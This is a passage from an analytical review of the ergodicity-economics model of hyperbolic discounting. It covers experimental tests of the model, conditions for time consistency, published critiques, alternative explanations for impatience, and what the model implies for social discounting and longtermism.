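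### Tests of the growth-rate rule

No published experiment appears to have tested the four versions of the model directly. Adamou and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that they were planning experiments. A good test would offer people the same pairs of payments in four settings, varying whether savings earned interest and whether an early payment brought the next choice forward.

The closest published work on people concerns payments with uncertain dates. Berman and Kirstein reanalysed two earlier experiments, one with 196 subjects and real payments, the other with 55 students and hypothetical ones. Subjects chose between options with the same payment and average wait, but different uncertainty about the date. The growth-rate rule predicts that they will be indifferent. Standard discounting theory predicts that everyone will choose the option with the more uncertain date, because the chance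 of an early payment outweighs the risk of a late one.

The share choosing the less uncertain date ranged from 37 to 73 percent in the first experiment and from 9 to 93 percent in the second. These results contradict the standard theory, but many of the splits were far from even, and an even split would not show that anyone was indifferent. Subjects also avoided uncertainty more when the average of the possible growth rates was higher relative to the long-run rate, which the growth-rate rule does not explain. Berman and Kirstein conclude that the data neither support nor falsify the rule, and suggest new experiments in which the rule predicts a definite choice.

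*Ergodicity Economics and Consumer Preferences*, a student project by Buch at Rutgers University, describes a choice between small, frequent payments and larger, less frequent ones, with and without compound interest. It tests a different rule, that people maximise the chance that their wealth will grow at all. Both payment plans end after the same number of days, so the project does not test the adaptive time frame. The abstract reports no results.

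Experiments on risk give the model some indirect support. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity in timed and non-timed respondents* describes a 2021 experiment by David Meder and colleagues, in which 18 people chose between gambles some 600 times under additive and multiplicative wealth dynamics. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) followed with a larger study, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, for which they registered their analyses in advance and estimated each participant's attitude to risk separately under the two dynamics. Participants changed how much risk they took, closely matching what would make their wealth grow fastest. This supports the assumption that people respond to how their wealth grows, but it does not test the time frame, the part of the model that produces hyperbolic discounting.

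## Does the model show that hyperbolic discounting is rational, and does it bear on valuing the future?

Adamou and colleagues describe their main contribution as a model that predicts hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal without violating the standard axioms of choice. These are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 for choices between gambles. The growth-rate rule satisfies completeness and transitivity because it can rank any two payments and its rankings never form a circle. The other two axioms, independence and continuity, restrict how a person ranks mixtures of gambles, so they place no restriction on choices between certain payments.

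This test is easy to pass. On any single date, a rule that gives each option a number and picks the highest is complete and transitive, and Laibson's model of weak self-control uses such a rule. Economists who call hyperbolic discounting irrational object instead that a person's choices on one date may be inconsistent with her choices on another.

### Conditions on choices over time

Yoram Halevy defined three conditions for this in 2015. The philosopher Craig Callender uses them in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* to examine the case for exponential discounting.

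- **Stationarity:** moving both payments further away by the same amount does not change which one she prefers today.
- **Time consistency:** moving only the date of decision does not change which one she prefers.
- **Time invariance:** moving the decision and both payments by the same amount does not change which one she prefers.

Any two of these imply the third. For example, suppose invariance and consistency hold. Her ranking stays the same when the decision and both payments move a year later (invariance), and when the decision alone then moves back to its original date (consistency). Together these steps move only the payments, so her preferences are also stationary.

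Fiona, the freelancer with additive wealth, prefers $2,500 in two years to $1,000 in one year. On the same day she would prefer $1,000 in six months to $2,500 in eighteen months, which violates stationarity. Six months later she chooses the $1,000 over the $2,500 she had planned to wait for, which violates time consistency. Her preferences are time-invariant because her rule uses only the amounts and the waits. If her wealth were multiplicative, even invariance could fail, because she might choose differently once she was richer.

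Stationarity matters because Tjalling Koopmans in 1960, and Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, built axiom systems in which it leads to exponential discounting. Callender thinks stationarity is not very convincing by itself, and that the best argument for it starts from the other two conditions, invariance and consistency. Invariance seems reasonable because a date has no importance in itself, and someone who violates consistency can be exploited. If Fiona owned a claim to $1,000 in a year, a trader could charge her a small fee to exchange it for $2,500 in two years, and another fee six months later to reverse the exchange.

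Callender doesn't find this argument convincing, because few people ever meet a trader who knows when they will change their minds. He adds that people's tastes and information change, and that someone who bought an orange car because she had wanted one ten years earlier would seem strange rather than rational.

A person can also discount hyperbolically and stay consistent if she gives up invariance. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) extends Strotz's result by working out which discount functions are consistent when the function may change over time. Fiona could stay consistent by always measuring growth from the day she made her plan. At every later review she would still compare $1,000 over one year with $2,500 over two, so she would never switch.

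### A change of circumstances

Adamou and colleagues accept that Fiona's preference between the payments reverses, but attribute this to "a change of circumstances and not of mind". On both dates she wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible, but a different payment achieves this once the horizon is shorter. They therefore deny that the model involves any inconsistency over time.

The reply is right about the rule but uses "consistency" in a different sense. Time consistency concerns the ranking of dated payments, and Fiona's ranking changes when only the date has changed. The person in Laibson's model could give the same defense, because she also applies one unchanging rule every day. Callender similarly objects to the idea that only a person's ultimate preferences need to stay the same, because with enough redescription one can find a constant preference behind any pattern of choices.

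Sometimes the circumstances do change. Callender cites a 2017 study in rural Nigeria by Janssens and colleagues, in which 43 percent of subjects violated time consistency. Those who did so with stationary preferences tended to be short of cash after an unexpected loss of income, when taking early money seems sensible.

The reward may also change. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a resource that grows by a fixed amount each year and an owner who discounts at a constant 5 percent. Waiting five years is worthwhile if the resource will grow by at least 28 percent in that time. In year 15 she waits, because it will grow by 33 percent. In year 20 she collects it, because it would grow by only 25 percent. The payments in Fiona's offer, by contrast, do not change.

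Still, the appeal to growth is more than a redescription, because one can calculate whether switching makes Fiona's wealth grow faster.

### If the choice recurs

Suppose that each time Fiona receives a payment, she can again choose between $1,000 in one year and $2,500 in two. The growth rates are calculated assuming this kind of repetition. If she always waits, she earns $1,250 a year. If she reviews her plan halfway through the first year, the rule gives $2,000 a year for the earlier payment and $1,667 for the later one, so she takes the $1,000. When the next offer arrives, she again plans to wait, and six months later she again changes her mind.

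| | Keeps to her plan | Reviews it after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | $2,500 every two years | $1,000 every year |
| Long-run growth rate | $1,250 a year | $1,000 a year |
| Total after six years | $7,500 | $6,000 |

She ends up with slower growth by choosing the faster growth at every review. $2,000 a year would be the right rate if she could earn $1,000 every six months, but the next $1,000 will take a full year. She should compare the extra $1,500 from waiting with what she could earn in the extra year, which is at most $1,250. That comparison does not involve the horizon, so it favours waiting on every date, and someone who used it would never reverse her preference.

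Fiona would therefore gain by paying up to $250 a year for a contract that prevented her from switching. Economists usually treat willingness to pay for such restrictions as a sign of a self-control problem. Switching loses her this money even if no trader exploits her, so Callender's doubts about exploitation do not apply to her loss.

Some hyperbolic choices still maximise growth. If one client repeatedly offered $1,000 after six months or $2,500 after eighteen, the $1,000 would be the better choice. Fiona is right to answer the two questions differently when they describe two different recurring offers. Growth maximisation can therefore justify violating stationarity, the pattern most experiments observe, but not abandoning a plan halfway through an unchanged offer. Switching would be right if the offer changed, for instance if a new client began to supply six-month projects at $1,000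 each.

### If the choice does not recur

With multiplicative wealth, the rule can mislead someone who makes only one choice. When Fiona has $500, she takes the $1,000 because her wealth grows faster that way under the rule. If no further opportunity arrives, she has $1,561 after two years, about half of what she would have had by waiting. Over those two years, her wealth grows by 57 percent a year, compared with 90 percent a year if she had waited.

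Borrowing would also be better than taking the $1,000. If she can borrow at 3 percent, she can get $2,426 in the first year against the $2,500 due in the second. She would have $2,941 after one year, instead of $1,515. Even at 90 percent, she could borrow slightly more than $1,000 against the later payment.

The early payment still has one advantage, because a loan gives Fiona money but does not free her from a two-year project. Whether that freedom justifies taking the early payment depends on how much her next job would pay. That amount is not given in the standard question, and she cannot infer it from how wealthy she is.

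### Criticism of ergodicity economics

Critics of ergodicity economics have focused on its theory of risk. In *The psychological and genes’ eye view of ergodicity economics*, Collins names two published critiques, by Doctor and colleagues and by Ford and Kay, and both concern choice under uncertainty. The discounting model itself appears to have no published critique, but some of the general objections also apply to it.

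Doctor, Wakker and Wang defend expected utility theory in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020). In that theory, a person weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. They deny that the theory assumes anything about averages over time. They also give an example in which the growth rate seems a poor guide to choosing between two processes. The first divides a person's wealth by 1,000 in each of three rounds, turning $10,000 into less than a cent. The second multiplies it by ten in each round, except for a one in 10,000 chance per round of losing practically everything. Almost everyone would choose the second process, which very probably yields $10 million. But if the rare loss is extreme enough, the first has the higher average growth rate.

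This example depends on chance, so it does not apply directly to guaranteed payments. The discounting model's version of it is the woman with $1 who prefers $1,000 in one year to $1 million in two years.

Another of their objections, which applies more directly, is that people care about more than their final wealth. They also want to spend money along the way, avoid large temporary drops in income and have more available while raising children. Fiona's growth rate depends only on her wealth at the start and at the end. If her rent is due before the later payment and she cannot borrow, the rent is a good reason to take the $1,000, but her growth rate would be the same without it.

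Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can exclude psychology, and that proponents of ergodicity economics misunderstand utility theory. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and nine colleagues, including Peters and Adamou, answered in the same issue with *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023). They object that Ford and Kay wrongly assume the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and they point to experiments in which its predictions differ from those of expected utility theory and do better. Ford and Kay (2024), in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, respond that Hulme and colleagues misread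 them and did not answer their criticism.

The dispute about how much uncertainty remains is irrelevant to discounting, because the model has no uncertainty. The objection about psychology is relevant. Two people with the same wealth and the same offer have the same growth rates, even if one of them needs $1,000 for an operation next year. Anyone who holds that both should therefore make the same choice has to explain why growth should outweigh everything else the two people want.

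Axioms have not settled this either. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, lists the conditions under which a person's preferences amount to maximising long-run growth. Besides familiar axioms, these include the assumption that she ranks uncertain paths of wealth by the long-run growth of some function of wealth. This makes the criterion precise but assumes much of what a critic would dispute. The agent also makes only one decision, and Lawson leaves the connection with consistency over time to future work.

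### Other explanations without bias

Hyperbolic discounting may still be rational even if the growth-rate rule fails to justify preference reversal. Callender argues that non-exponential discounting is often rational because the passage of time is hard to separate from the other changes that come with it. People age, for example, and their remaining lifespan affects what a new roof or another child is worth to them. Callender would therefore put less effort into correcting people's discounting and more into finding out when it is sensible.

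Tannira and Bettencourt develop this idea mathematically, without citing the growth-rate model. In their framework a person waits as long as the reward grows faster than her discount rate, and that rate can come from hazards such as death, interruption or decay. If she faces many possible hazard rates with an average of h, and their spread follows a gamma distribution with shape n, her discount function is

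(1 + ht/n)^(–n).

With n = 1, this function is the ordinary hyperbola, as in Sozou's model. As n increases, the hazard rates become more alike and the function approaches the exponential. Mortality alone would give discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in experiments, so other hazards or disadvantages of waiting must account for most of the impatience.

Poor foresight can also produce a hyperbola, even in someone who gives the future full weight. Suppose she can only estimate how good a future event will be, and that the variance of her error grows in proportion to the time t until it happens. She should then rely less on her estimate and more on what such events are usually like. If the usual value is zero, she should multiply her estimate by

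(variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of error) = 1/(1 + at),

where a is the yearly increase in error variance divided by the variance of true values. With a = 1 per year, she should on average value an event worth $100 to her at $50 if it is a year away. As it approaches she learns more about it, so she can change her mind without being inconsistent.

In these explanations, as in Adamou and colleagues' model, impatience comes from a person's situation rather than from a fixed taste for the present. An experiment could distinguish between them. A convincing guarantee of payment should make people more patient if they are worried about hazards, and a vivid description of the later reward should do so if they have trouble imagining it. Neither should affect Fiona, who would become more patient only if taking the early payment no longer let her make her next choice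 sooner.

### Valuing society's future

Governments also discount when they compare a policy's present costs with benefits decades away. Part of the debate is about pure time preference, which means giving wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. Callender quotes Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, who both rejected it.

The growth-rate model cannot bear on this debate, because it describes one person's money and contains no measure of wellbeing. Someone who cares equally about every year of her life can still discount money at the interest rate, because money received early earns interest. A person with strong pure time preference could invest in the same way and spend the proceeds sooner.

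Economists make a similar distinction for society. In the standard formula that Tannira and Bettencourt derive, the discount rate for consumption is

pure time preference + η × growth rate of consumption,

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. If η is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, a government should discount future consumption at 3 percent, even if it gives future people's wellbeing exactly the same weight as that of people today.

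The model's adaptive time frame is also a poor fit for a government. Fiona has to finish one project before she starts another, but a government can run many at once, so an early payoff from one does not usually let it start the next one sooner. With a fixed time frame and money that earns interest, the model gives only exponential discounting.

Applying the mixed form to public policy anyway would give the distant future less weight than exponential discounting does. The declining discount rates that economists often associate with concern for future generations come from uncertainty instead. Martin Weitzman's 2001 argument for them averages over possible rates, as the hazard model above does. The table compares the weights on a later benefit, using 3 percent for the exponential, the same interest rate and a ten-year horizon for the mixed form, and an average rate of 3 percent with n = 1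 for the uncertain case.

| Delay in years | Exponential | Mixed form | Uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.370 | 0.769 |
| 50 | 0.223 | 0.037 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.0045 | 0.250 |

After a hundred years, the mixed form gives a benefit one eleventh of its exponential weight, while the uncertain rate gives it five times its exponential weight. The discount rate of the mixed form falls from 13 percent a year towards 3 percent, so it is always above the exponential rate. The uncertain rate also falls, but from 3 percent towards zero, because at long delays the average depends almost entirely on the lowest possible rates.

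### Ergodicity and longtermism

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, applies Peters's ideas to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It concerns repeated gambles, not discounting. Its main example is a button with a 90 percent chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10 percent chance of ending the world. Each press raises expected happiness, but in a simulation of 500 worlds that kept pressing, all had ended after 59 rounds. The post concludes that Peters's approach is needed for such repeated gambles.

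The post assumes a social discount rate of zero and reduces the weight of future happiness only by the risk of extinction. If that risk is constant, the weight falls exponentially over time. The post suggests that the loss from extinction could be infinite, but a commenter pointed out that constant happiness and constant risk give a finite total. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, for example, the expected future is worth 1,000 years of present happiness.

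Other commenters argued that ordinary risk aversion already explains why someone would refuse the button. Ford added that any finite series of gambles can be rewritten as a single one. For example, two rounds of Peters's coin toss are the same as one gamble with a 25 percent chance of losing 64 percent, a 50 percent chance of losing 10 percent and a 25 percent chance of gaining 125 percent. Anyone who proposes a rule that treats single and repeated gambles differently must therefore explain which description is right.

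One comment that does apply to the discounting model is that ergodicity economics measures additive gambles in dollars and multiplicative ones as percentages, so it cannot compare the two kinds. The same problem arises with dated payments. Fiona can rank any two payments only because the model assumes that her wealth grows in the same way whichever she takes. If one option would leave her living on wages and the other on investments, she would have to compare dollars per year with percent per year, which the rule cannot do.
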